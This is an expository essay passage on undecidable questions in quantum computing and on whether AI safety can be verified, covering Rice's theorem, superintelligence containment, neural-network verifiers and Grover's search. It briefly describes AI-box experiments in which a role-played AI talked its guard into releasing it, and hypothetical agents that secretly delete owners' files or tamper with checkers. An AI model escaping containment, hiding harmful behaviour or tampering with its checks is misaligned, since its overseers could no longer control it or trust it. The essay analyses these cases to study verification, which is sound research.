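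*Feynman Meets Turing* (Böck, Boche and Fitzek, 2026) proves that if a quantum programming language can describe every computable unitary matrix, no algorithm can list exactly its valid descriptions, even for matrices that act on a single qubit. In an ordinary language such as C++, a program that compiles is valid even if it later runs forever. But a matrix must have all its entries, so a text whose calculation of an entry never ends doesn't describe a matrix. Any compiler for such a quantum language must therefore accept some meaningless texts that nobody can reliably detect.

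The real-number objection fails despite this difficulty, because each valid description is still a finite text that a machine can copy and pass to a checker. The difficulty disappears if the language has a fixed list of gates, as in the usual circuit model, because an algorithm can then easily check whether a text describes a circuit. Circuits built from these gates can approximate all other circuits as closely as we like.

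### Checking quantum programs

A quantum computer can run every ordinary program, so a checker that decides how quantum programs behave would also have to decide how ordinary ones behave, which Rice's theorem rules out.

A quantum program can halt with probability 1 even though it could in principle run forever. *On the Hardness of Analyzing Quantum Programs Quantitatively* (2023) gives the example of one that applies a Hadamard gate to a qubit, measures it, and repeats until the result is 0. If the qubit starts at 0, each round ends the program with probability 1/2, so it takes two rounds on average. It would run forever only if every measurement gave 1, which has probability 0.

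The paper proves that deciding whether an arbitrary quantum program halts with probability 1 is exactly as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every input, so even a halting oracle would not be enough. A search can confirm that the halting probability exceeds any one target, such as 99 per cent or 99.9 per cent, but establishing probability 1 would mean confirming infinitely many targets. The difficulty comes from chance, not quantum mechanics, since the problem is equally hard for ordinary programs that toss coins.

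For these results the paper allows only gates whose entries are algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. For example, 1/√2 is algebraic because it solves 2x<sup>2</sup> = 1. An algorithm can tell whether two algebraic numbers are equal, but no algorithm can do this for all computable numbers, because two of them might agree for a trillion digits and then differ. Without the restriction, some questions about programs would be undecidable merely because of the arithmetic. The paper also reports that an algorithm can search for upper bounds on a program's average cost if the bounds are restricted to polynomials of limited degree, though the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the program.

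Another way to check a program is to state a condition that holds before it runs and one that should hold afterwards, then try to prove that the program leads from the first to the second. *An Effective Quantum Hoare Logic for Hybrid Quantum Programs with Unbounded Loops* (2026) proves that, in its language of conditions, checking whether a quantum program does this is at least as hard as checking that an ordinary program runs forever. This is true even when the quantum program does nothing, because the difficulty comes from the conditions, which can contain an infinite sum that equals zero exactly when some claim about all whole numbers is true.

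### Measurement results that can never occur

Undecidable questions also arise for quantum devices far simpler than a computer. *Quantum measurement occurrence is undecidable* (Eisert, Müller and Gogolin, 2011) considers a device that measures a particle and gives one of several results. The particle then enters an identical device, then another, and so on. The undecidable question is whether there is a finite sequence of results that can never occur, whatever state the particle starts in.

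For some devices, it is easy to tell whether any sequence of results can never occur. If the device only measures a qubit repeatedly, the sequence 0, 1 can never occur, because the second measurement repeats the first result. If the device also applies a Hadamard gate after each measurement, the next result is always equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every sequence can occur. Eisert and colleagues proved that no algorithm can give the right answer for every device, even if all the devices have nine possible results and a state with 15 amplitudes, and the checker has an exact description of the device in rational numbers.

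In their model, each measurement result has a matrix. To find the probability of a sequence of results, we multiply the starting state by their matrices in order and take the squared length of the final vector. A sequence is impossible for every starting state exactly when the product of its matrices is zero. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every set of eight 3 × 3 integer matrices, whether some product of them, with repetitions allowed, is the zero matrix. Eisert and colleagues built each of the eight into the matrix of one measurement result, then added a ninth result so that the probabilities would sum to 1. The device has an impossible sequence exactly when some product of the original matrices is zero.

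The corresponding question about a classical device is decidable. A classical device's matrices contain probabilities, which are never negative, so the terms added when multiplying them cannot cancel. Whether a product is zero depends only on which entries are zero, so we can replace every positive entry with a 1. A 3 × 3 matrix has only 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 patterns of 0s and 1s. If any product is zero, some product of at most 512 matrices is, so a finite search settles the question. With negative entries, the exact values matter. For example, 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) is zero, but 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) is not. Eisert and colleagues therefore attribute the undecidability to destructive interference.

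Eisert and colleagues show that the result depends only partly on telling a probability of exactly zero from a tiny one. For each device, they calculate a positive number δ such that any sequence of n results, starting from a completely random state, has probability either zero or at least δ<sup>n</sup>. It is therefore equally undecidable whether any sequence has probability below δ<sup>n</sup>. But δ<sup>n</sup> shrinks exponentially as n grows, so an experimenter would still need extraordinary precision for long sequences.

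None of this makes quantum computers more powerful than Turing machines. A Turing machine can calculate the probability of any given sequence by multiplying the matrices. It can also check the sequences in order of length, and will find an impossible one if one exists. But no algorithm can confirm, for every device without an impossible sequence, that it has none. Running the device doesn't help, because each run produces only one sequence. With nine possible results there are about 10<sup>19</sup> sequences of length 20, and the question covers every length. Eisert and colleagues point out that the problem is also undecidable for a quantum computer.

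The comparison is between questions about quantum devices and questions about classical devices, not between quantum and classical computers answering the same question. The classical devices have finitely many states and no tape. Questions about the behaviour of a classical machine with an unlimited tape are also undecidable.

Researchers have found undecidable questions about many other quantum systems. One, from *(Un)decidable Problems about Reachability of Quantum Systems* (2014), is whether some series of permitted operations ever brings a system into a given set of states. Another concerns the gap between the lowest and next-lowest energies of a very large system. The usual proof, described in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026), encodes a universal Turing machine in the system so that the gap depends on whether the machine halts. *Undecidable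 quantum storage* (2026) shows that no algorithm can tell from the noise rate whether a fixed quantum circuit preserves the information stored in it.

Small changes to a question can make it decidable. In *The quantum smooth label cover problem is undecidable*, Culf, Mastel and colleagues (2025) proved that one form of a quantum labelling problem is undecidable. The task is to label the points of a network so that neighbouring labels fit together, and in the quantum version, players who share entanglement answer questions about the labels. An efficient algorithm exists for a related form in which each label allows only one label at each neighbouring point.

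Quantum devices are sometimes easier to analyse than classical ones. *Decidable and undecidable problems about quantum automata* compares quantum and classical machines that have a fixed finite memory, read a string of symbols and accept it with some probability. No algorithm can decide whether a classical machine of this kind accepts any string with probability strictly above a given threshold, but the question is decidable for the quantum machines in the paper. Whether a machine accepts any string with probability at least equal to the threshold is undecidable for both.

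## Arguments that AI behaviour cannot be verified

Rice's theorem has persuaded some people that nobody can ever prove an advanced AI system safe. They make the argument in journals and in online discussions, and some add that quantum computers would not help. Its steps are:

1. An AI system can be any program whatever.
2. Safe behaviour is a non-trivial semantic property of programs.
3. By Rice's theorem, no Turing machine can decide for every program whether it has such a property.
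4. A quantum computer can decide only what a Turing machine can.
5. Therefore no universal verifier exists, meaning one procedure that takes any program and always gives the right answer about whether it behaves safely.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But people who use the argument tend to conclude that nobody could prove any fully general AI safe. That stronger claim needs another premise, and it is hard to find a true one.

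### All programs and one program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known version of this argument. The paper argues that total containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle because of limits inherent in computing.

The proof has the same outline as the one about DELETE, but the outcome is harm to people. The program runs a second program, which we assume is harmless, and harms people only if the second program halts. A checker that always detected harm would therefore solve the halting problem. According to the Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the researchers also argue that no algorithm can always tell whether a machine is more intelligent than people.

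The proof is about a checker that works for every program, so it doesn't rule out proving things about a particular one. For example, we can prove in one line that the two-rule machine that adds 1 to a row of 1s never outputs DELETE, because neither rule writes anything except a 1. Researchers in Cambridge replied in a 2021 piece from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of AI safety. One of them said more bluntly in an online thread, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, that this type of reasoning proves too much, because if it worked, we could not show that any program had any property.

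Another common reply uses a programmable calculator. If we ignore its limited memory, it can run any program, so Rice's theorem applies to the programs people might type into it. Nobody concludes from this that a calculator can't be safe. Whatever program it runs, it can only change its own display and memory, so it will never delete a file on a laptop. Because every program on the calculator has this property, the property is trivial for calculators and the theorem does not apply to it.

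The same reply applies to the containment argument. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* relies on the assumption that a superintelligence will contain a program that includes every program a universal machine can run. But being able to run any program is different from being able to take any action. Suppose a machine can do harm only by pressing a certain button. No procedure can decide, for every computer able to press the button, whether it will. But an engineer can still build a useful machine with no access to the button, or one that shuts down if it gets too close.

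Isolating a machine is hard in practice. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, by the physicist Matthew Fox, describes five experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, played an AI that could communicate only by text chat. In three of them, he persuaded the person guarding him to let him out. These results are a good reason not to rely on human guards, but they have nothing to do with computability.

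### Choosing a program one can prove things about

Designers don't have to accept an arbitrary program and then try to analyse it. They can pick one that comes with a proof.

Some programming languages already work like this. As a commenter in the same thread points out, a program in Coq, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, must pass a type checker, and every program that passes is certain to halt. The type checker doesn't decide halting in general, because it must also reject some programs that would have halted. The accepted programs that turn numbers into numbers can be put in a numbered list, and each always gives an output. A program that takes n, runs the nth program in the list on n and adds 1 to the result therefore always halts, but for every n, its output on n differs from the nth program's. So no program that Coq accepts computes the same function.

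Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend the same approach for AI. They agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given standard. Their informal proof uses a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then acts contrary to the verdict. They propose instead building systems from a finite set of components that have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. For example, if two programs never output a negative number, then neither does a program that adds or multiplies their outputs, although one that subtracts them might. This method gives infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it has the property.

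The journalist Pearson (2016), writing about an early version of the containment paper, already reported the objection that we might make an algorithm behave properly from the start, even if no other algorithm can predict it. Manuel Alfonseca answered that if superintelligent AI were possible, he believed it would not be feasible to ensure that it never caused harm. He may be right, but this is an opinion about engineering that the theorem doesn't support.

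Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the same point. Russell puts our chances of controlling a highly intelligent machine at roughly zero if it arrived as a black box, as though from outer space. Fortunately, people decide what goes into the machines they build. Fox adds that this control is partly theoretical at present, because engineers choose how to train a neural network but don't write the rules it follows, and nobody understands well how the most advanced networks work. I think anyone hoping for proof by design should worry about this far more than about Rice's theorem.

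### One program can be hard too

Sometimes we cannot verify even a single, specific program. A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as with 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. All known perfect numbers are even, and mathematicians have tried for centuries without success to determine whether an odd one exists. An AI agent could do useful work while testing the odd numbers one after another in the background, and delete its owner's files if it ever found a perfect one. To know whether this agent would stay safe for ever, we would have to know whether an odd perfect number exists.

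Whether the agent will ever find an odd perfect number is decidable in the technical sense, as any single yes-or-no question is, but that doesn't tell the owner the answer. Mathematicians have shown that an odd perfect number would need at least 1,500 digits, and an agent that tests numbers in order would never get that far in practice. The owner could therefore prove the agent harmless for the next billion years without knowing whether it would stay harmless for ever. A simpler option would be to remove the test from the agent.

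If a formal system proves only true statements and a computer can list its proofs, then at least one program never outputs DELETE but the system can't prove that it never does. Otherwise, we could decide whether any given program ever outputs DELETE by testing it on more and more inputs while searching for a proof that it never does. One of the two would eventually succeed, but Rice's theorem rules out such a decision procedure. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches a similar result from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and infers that a verifier based on such a system must miss some safe AIs. The inference is correct, but a designer doesn't need to build any of the AIs that the verifier misses.

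### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always halts, certifies every safe program and never certifies an unsafe one. A checker that doesn't have to certify every safe program is easy to build. For example, a checker could certify a program only if it contains no instruction to write the letter D. This checker always halts, and it is sound for the property of never outputting DELETE. It isn't complete, because it returns "don't know" for many harmless programs that sometimes write a D.

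Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, said in the press release that a containment algorithm is unusable because, while it is running, you would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI. A deadline deals with this practical problem. If the verifier hasn't certified a system within a week, the system doesn't run. Because the verifier is incomplete, some harmless systems will never run.

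Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that some such cost is unavoidable, because no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. Tractable here means that the running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system. Any two of the three are possible together:

- an exact solver for neural networks can be sound and complete, but may take exponential time;
- a verifier that covers only a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast;
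- a verifier that always outputs "aligned" is fast and never rejects an aligned system, but it is worthless.

Whether a system is aligned is undecidable for Turing-complete systems and NP-hard to decide for ordinary neural networks, so there is probably no fast method that always works. A second argument, which Agarwal calls the statistical barrier, is that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any such set of inputs, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same outputs on every input in the set. A sound verifier has to reject both, so it is not complete.

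Agarwal illustrates the barrier with a simple system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than its parameter θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output for every input outside the narrow interval between those values, so a tester who never tries an input in that interval can't tell them apart.

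But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and this system is just the number θ. A verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. The proof works only for a verifier that is limited to sending inputs and looking at outputs, and the definition doesn't include that limit. Even a verifier limited in this way could run a single test at x = 0.05, the known threshold. The test gives 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, which is the right verdict on every system except the one with θ exactly 0.05.

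The barrier applies to people who can test a model only from outside, as in much of today's evaluation. A verifier that can read the model's parameters has only the computing problem to overcome.

Agarwal's experiment shows the difference. It used a neural network with 32 hidden units, trained to keep its output at 0.5 or more for every input in a certain square. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the output from the network's weights. It certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square and was inconclusive about the largest ones. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but the method doesn't work by trying inputs, so a shortage of tests can't explain the failure. The calculated limits may have been too loose. The network was also only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of points, so it may not have had the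 property over the whole square.

### Does safety depend only on outputs?

Fox objects to the premise that safe behaviour is a semantic property. He distinguishes properties of functions from what he calls traits of machines, which can also depend on how a machine arrives at its output. Two programs that compute the same function may differ in their traits. For example, one might take a second to run and the other a year, or one might write a secret on its tape and then erase it, so that anyone watching the memory learns the secret even though the output never reveals it.

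Fox suspects that most of the traits we want in an AI are of this kind. He imagines a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. A program that always made good choices an hour too late would not be a moral driver. If being moral requires speed, slowing a program down can make it immoral without changing the function it computes. In that case, being moral is not a semantic property, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to infer from the theorem that containment is undecidable, and he considers the question still open.

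Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly, but a similar result still holds. For any program M and input x, we can write a program that receives a row of n 1s, runs M on x for n steps, and outputs DELETE if M has halted by then and OK if it hasn't. This program always answers quickly, because its running time grows only modestly with n. Yet it outputs DELETE on some input exactly if M halts on x. So even among programs that always answer quickly, no algorithm can decide which ones never output DELETE, and adding a speed limit to the definition of "safe" is not enough to make safety decidable. Fox also proves that some traits that Rice's theorem doesn't cover are undecidable, and he doesn't claim that safety is decidable.

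### Machines that halt and machines that are finite

Melo and colleagues propose requiring every AI system to reach a final state in finitely many steps. The journal version of their paper has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

A standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts. If every input is L bits long, there are 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs. A computer can run the network on each one and pass the input and output to a judge function, which returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A language model might in principle produce text forever, but its makers cap the length. Halting is no longer guaranteed if someone runs the model in a loop, as an agent that keeps acting and determines when to stop. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee with a counter that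 eventually forces the agent into a final state.

Halting alone does not make alignment decidable, however. A program that runs M for n steps halts on every input, but whether such a program ever outputs DELETE is still undecidable. The check is possible because there are only 2<sup>L</sup> inputs. A limit on the number of steps, the same for every input, would also make it possible. Melo and colleagues are right that alignment becomes decidable with either restriction. They add that checking every input may be hopelessly slow, and that a decidable question can still have the answer "no".

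They also describe a simpler safeguard: run the judge on each output before releasing it, and replace any rejected output with a harmless one. This guarantees that every released output passes the judge, and nobody has to analyse the model. But harmful outputs can still get through if the judge fails to recognise them. For example, a judge that examined one letter at a time would approve each letter of "DELETE" without detecting the word.

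Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has, and this matters for the premise that an AI system can be any program. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models are not Turing-complete in the sense the theorem requires, because they have fixed context windows (limits on how much text they can take into account at once) and numbers of finite precision. Researchers have proved that some transformers, the kind of network behind these models, are Turing-complete, but only under particular conditions. An agent that saves notes to files has much more memory than its context window provides, but its disk space is still finite.

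Melo and colleagues reply that finiteness alone is not much help to an engineer, because checking every state of a computer takes a much bigger computer, which would then need checking itself. They want limits that bring the number of steps down to something like 2<sup>80</sup>, whereas a machine with one megabit of memory has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states. This is a fair point about exhaustive search, but a proof can cover all the states without checking each one. A program that counts from 0 to 10<sup>300</sup> and writes OK after each number passes through more than 10<sup>300</sup> states, yet anyone who reads its code can see that it never writes DELETE.

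### From one finite system to all of them

Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite machines would not make its behaviour verifiable. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide which sentences of first-order logic, the logic of "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not", are true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and a list of which ones are connected.

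The proof again encodes Turing machines. For any machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a run of M from its start to the moment it halts. The run is laid out on a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each cell of the tape. If M halts, the run fits on a finite grid, so the sentence is true in some finite structure. If M runs forever, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that recognised the sentences true in every finite structure would therefore recognise the machines that run forever.

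Gumbau Mezquita accepts that we can check any one finite system by exhaustive search. But no algorithm can establish, in general, that a safety property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita claims that AI needs this stronger guarantee because a system that modifies itself might turn into any of them.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rebut Melo and colleagues, who want to check one system of known size. The theorem concerns all finite structures, and because there are infinitely many of them, the general question is again undecidable. A system on a real computer can reach only the configurations that fit in the memory it has or could acquire. If it might acquire more, engineers have to assume a higher limit, but the number of configurations below any limit is finite. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, also does not rule out proofs about individual programs.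 Textbooks prove sorting programs correct for lists of every length, although nobody could test them on every length.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also has a theorem about self-modification, represented as a rule that turns each program into its successor. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. It assumes, among other conditions, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

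A toy example meets all the theorem's conditions. Call a program safe if it halts on every input and never outputs 7, and let each modification add 1 to all the program's outputs. A program that always outputs 6 is safe, but its successor always outputs 7. By the theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next modification will preserve its status. But a program that always outputs 8 stays safe forever, because its successors always output 9, then 10, and so on.

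Gumbau Mezquita infers from the theorem that permanent certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing the function it computes. The inference is mistaken, because the program that starts at 8 changes its function at every step and we have just certified it permanently. Like Rice's theorem, this theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program.

Designers can also choose the rule for when a system replaces its code. They might require a fixed checker to first confirm a proof that the new version is safe. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical. If the first version is safe, all later ones are too, as long as the proof system is sound and the AI can't tamper with the checker. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a system limited to a small set of permitted changes can fall outside the theorem but loses some capacity for self-improvement.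 The loss might be large, since the system would have to forgo every improvement it couldn't prove safe.

The paper also argues that having one AI supervise another would not solve the problem. Only a supervisor as expressive as the AI could audit it fully, and that supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. This argument assumes that the supervisor has to work out the AI's behaviour for itself. If the AI has to supply a proof, the supervisor can be a short program that people check once.

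Another theorem in the paper shows that any verifier that examines a finite set of outputs can certify a system that misbehaves on some other input. Like Agarwal's barrier, this result is limited to verifiers that rely on outputs alone. If a program's code makes it write OK whatever the input, a verifier can establish this for infinitely many inputs by reading the code, without testing any.

### What the quantum premise adds

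The quantum premise is true for the standard model of quantum computing. Someone who accepts the other premises therefore can't avoid the conclusion by proposing a quantum verifier, because a Turing machine could simulate it. The adversary that Melo and colleagues describe doesn't need a quantum computer either. An ordinary program could simulate the quantum verifier, work out the verdict on itself and do the opposite, although the simulation might take so long that no actual AI could finish it.

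The weak steps in the argument from Rice's theorem are weak whatever kind of computer does the checking. The lack of a method that works for all programs doesn't show that a particular program can't be verified. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model with a fixed context window, and designers can still choose systems they can prove things about. People who defend the argument by insisting that even quantum computers can't get round Rice's theorem are defending its strongest premise, so they don't address these weaknesses.

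AI systems that run on quantum computers also can't decide more than a Turing machine can. Fox argues more generally that no intelligent machine could compute anything a Turing machine can't, because the machine would be a physical system, a quantum computer could simulate any physical system, and a Turing machine could simulate the quantum computer. This is in effect an argument for the physical Church-Turing thesis, which nobody has proved. For an AI on a standard quantum computer, however, the theorem that a Turing machine can simulate that computer is enough. However intelligent the AI was, it could not decide for every program, including rival AIs and any successors it might consider building, whether that program was safe.

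The person who started the online thread suggested that if no AI can reliably tell from another's source code how it makes decisions, then one AI could not use such knowledge to blackmail another. The reply, as before, is that an AI can't work out how every possible program makes decisions, but it might well do so for a particular program, especially if the code were easy to analyse.

### Nobody has defined "safe"

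Rice's theorem applies to properties with an exact definition, such as never outputting DELETE, but "safe" doesn't have an exact definition yet. Fox notes that Alfonseca and colleagues assume a precise enough notion of harming humans. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has supplied the judge function, and they say that defining it is the main practical difficulty with their filter.

Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben on the difficulty of defining harm. It is unclear whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts. The definition also needs a threshold for how likely the harm must be, because almost any action could lead to harm and a machine that followed a definition without one would never do anything. In other cases people disagree about the right answer, as when a machine doctor has to choose between a patient's wishes and the patient's health.

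Until someone settles such questions, nobody can prove either that an AI is safe in the full sense or that its safety is undecidable. Engineers can define narrower properties and sometimes prove them, for example that a program never changes files outside a certain folder. But a proof about a program's outputs doesn't cover their effects, since the same paragraph of chemistry may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another.

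A computer can help check whether a system meets a definition, but it can't settle whether the definition captures what people meant. Russell has proposed that machines learn what people want, which might produce a better definition than anyone could write by hand. People would still have to judge whether the machine had learned the right thing, and neither a quantum computer nor even an oracle for the halting problem would help them do that.

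## Finite AI systems and how much quantum speed-up helps

If a neural network takes inputs of limited length, it is decidable whether any of them produces a given bad output, because a computer could try them all. The obstacle is the time this would take, so a faster kind of computer might help.

### Why checking a network is hard

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets a given set of linear conditions, which compare weighted sums of the inputs or outputs with fixed numbers. For example, the conditions could describe an image that differs only slightly from a certain photograph of a stop sign but scores higher as a speed limit sign than as a stop sign.

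A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be converted into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

A test set in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, uses such a conversion. It starts from a standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a logical formula. A clause might be "x or y or not z". If we write true as 1 and false as 0, the unit ReLU(z − x − y) outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network with one such unit per clause can add up the outputs, and the total is 0 exactly when every clause is true. Further units check that each input is exactly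 0 or 1. Deciding whether the network ever outputs 0 on such inputs therefore solves the logical problem.

Once somebody has found a bad input, it is quick to check. A safety certificate has to establish that a network has no bad input, and no equally short evidence is known for that.

### What classical verifiers can do

The best verifiers calculate limits on each unit's output over a whole region of inputs instead of trying inputs one at a time, and they split the region if the limits are too loose. For example, suppose a network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the simplest upper limit on the sum is 2, which is too high. If we split the region at x = 0, one of the units is always 0 in each half, so the limit falls to 1 and the proof is complete. In the worst case, each additional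 unit doubles the number of pieces to check.

An annual competition called VNN-COMP compares these tools. A tool called α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*. It won again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the main part of the 2025 competition it settled 2,575 of 2,699 questions, each by a proof or a counterexample. Its results on five sets of networks, two of them from the competition's extended part, were:

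| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Questions settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

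The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Results for the largest network were good partly because some of its questions allowed only a single pixel to change, whereas the organisers of the transformer test had removed the easy questions beforehand. The 2026 competition covered a similar range of sizes, from about 100 to 138 million parameters. Today's largest language models have many billions, and memory is one obstacle to verifying networks that large. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al.) reduces this problem by splitting a network into parts and verifying each under assumptions about the others. It reports settling nearly seven times as many problems as earlier verifiers in a test with seven networks and 140 properties.

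Almost all these questions are narrow, such as whether a small change to an image can alter its label. The closest to AI safety in the usual sense concerned two tiny text classifiers, one that recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one that recognises medical questions. The task was to prove that the classifier would still recognise a question after rewording, with a box of numerical inputs representing the possible rewordings. α,β-CROWN proved this in 433 cases and found a counterexample in the other 647. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that such verified classifiers could screen what people send to a larger model. That seems more realistic with current tools than verifying the larger model itself.

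Verifiers can also be wrong. α,β-CROWN produced counterexamples to all 50 problems in one set, but a rival tool, CORA, claimed to have proved 18 of them. Some disagreements come from rounding, because the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules in 2026. A counterexample that works only with a small tolerance still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. That year's runner-up, Vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI system. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

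### Grover's search

In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that searches N candidates in about √N steps. To look for a bad input, it works as follows:

1. Put all N inputs into a superposition with equal amplitudes, 1/√N each.
2. Run the network on the superposition, test its outputs against the specification, and reverse the sign of the amplitude on every bad input. Then run the network backwards to clear its working, as in Bennett's reversible machine.
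3. Calculate the average m of all the amplitudes and replace each amplitude a with 2m − a. (A fixed series of gates does this without anyone reading the amplitudes.)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√N times, then measure. Run the network once more on the result to confirm that it is bad.

Suppose there are four inputs and the third is bad. The amplitudes start at 1/2 each, and step 2 changes them to 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2. Their average is 1/4, so step 3 turns each 1/2 into 0 and the −1/2 into 1. After this one round, a measurement is certain to give the bad input.

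When N is large, each of the early rounds adds about 2/√N to the bad input's amplitude, so the amplitude gets close to 1 after a number of rounds proportional to √N. Each try in a random classical search adds only about 1/N to the *probability* of success, so that search needs about N tries. Running too many quantum rounds makes the amplitude fall again. If the number of bad inputs is unknown, the usual remedy is to choose the number of rounds at random and repeat the search.

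For inputs of 60 bits, N is 2<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, and Grover's search needs only about 8 × 10<sup>8</sup> rounds. But for inputs of 1,000 bits it still needs about 2<sup>500</sup> rounds, or 10<sup>150</sup>, which no computer could ever complete.

Good classical methods can do far better than this by using the network's structure. In the transformer test, each of 3,072 numbers in an image could change by up to one step of brightness in either direction. Even if we count only whole steps, there are 3<sup>3072</sup> possible images, or about 10<sup>1466</sup>, so Grover's search would need about 10<sup>733</sup> rounds. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of these cases within a limit of 100 seconds each.

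Grover's search also gives a weaker kind of assurance, because finding nothing never proves that there is no bad input. Repeating the search can make the chance of having missed one tiny, but only if the quantum computer worked properly. If the search does find a bad input, anyone can check it. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) adds that such searches easily fail if the test gives random answers. Someone checking a language model that picks its words at random would have to fix the random choices in advance or treat them as part of the input.

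### Can a better quantum algorithm do more?

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can improve on Grover's by more than a constant factor if it can only test candidates, without using any knowledge of how the test works.

To see why, suppose a search runs when no input is bad. Each test spreads a total probability of 1 over the N inputs, so T tests spread a total of T, and at least one input receives no more than T/N. Making that input bad changes the algorithm's final vector by at most 2T/√N. With 2<sup>60</sup> inputs and a million tests, the change is at most about 0.002, far too small for a measurement to detect reliably. The change becomes noticeable only once T is close to √N.

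The proof doesn't cover algorithms that exploit the structure of a network, as classical verifiers do. Ashley Montanaro showed in 2020 that a quantum computer can speed up branch and bound, a classical technique that splits a problem into parts and discards those that simple bounds rule out. The gain is again nearly quadratic, so a search through a million subproblems might take thousands of quantum steps. This is more promising than searching through raw inputs, but it doesn't make an exponential number of subproblems manageable.

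A polynomial-time quantum method for verifying every ReLU network could be used to solve every problem in NP, so BQP would contain NP. Complexity theorists widely doubt that it does, though nobody has ruled it out. Shor's algorithm does not show otherwise, because factoring has a special periodic structure and is not known to be NP-complete.

### The cost of each step

Counting only the rounds in Grover's search understates the computation it needs, because each round has to run the whole network as a quantum circuit, once forwards and once backwards. *Stochastic Neural Networks for Quantum Devices* (2026) uses a trained network as the test in a small-scale Grover search to generate data, but notes that the leading networks have billions of parameters.

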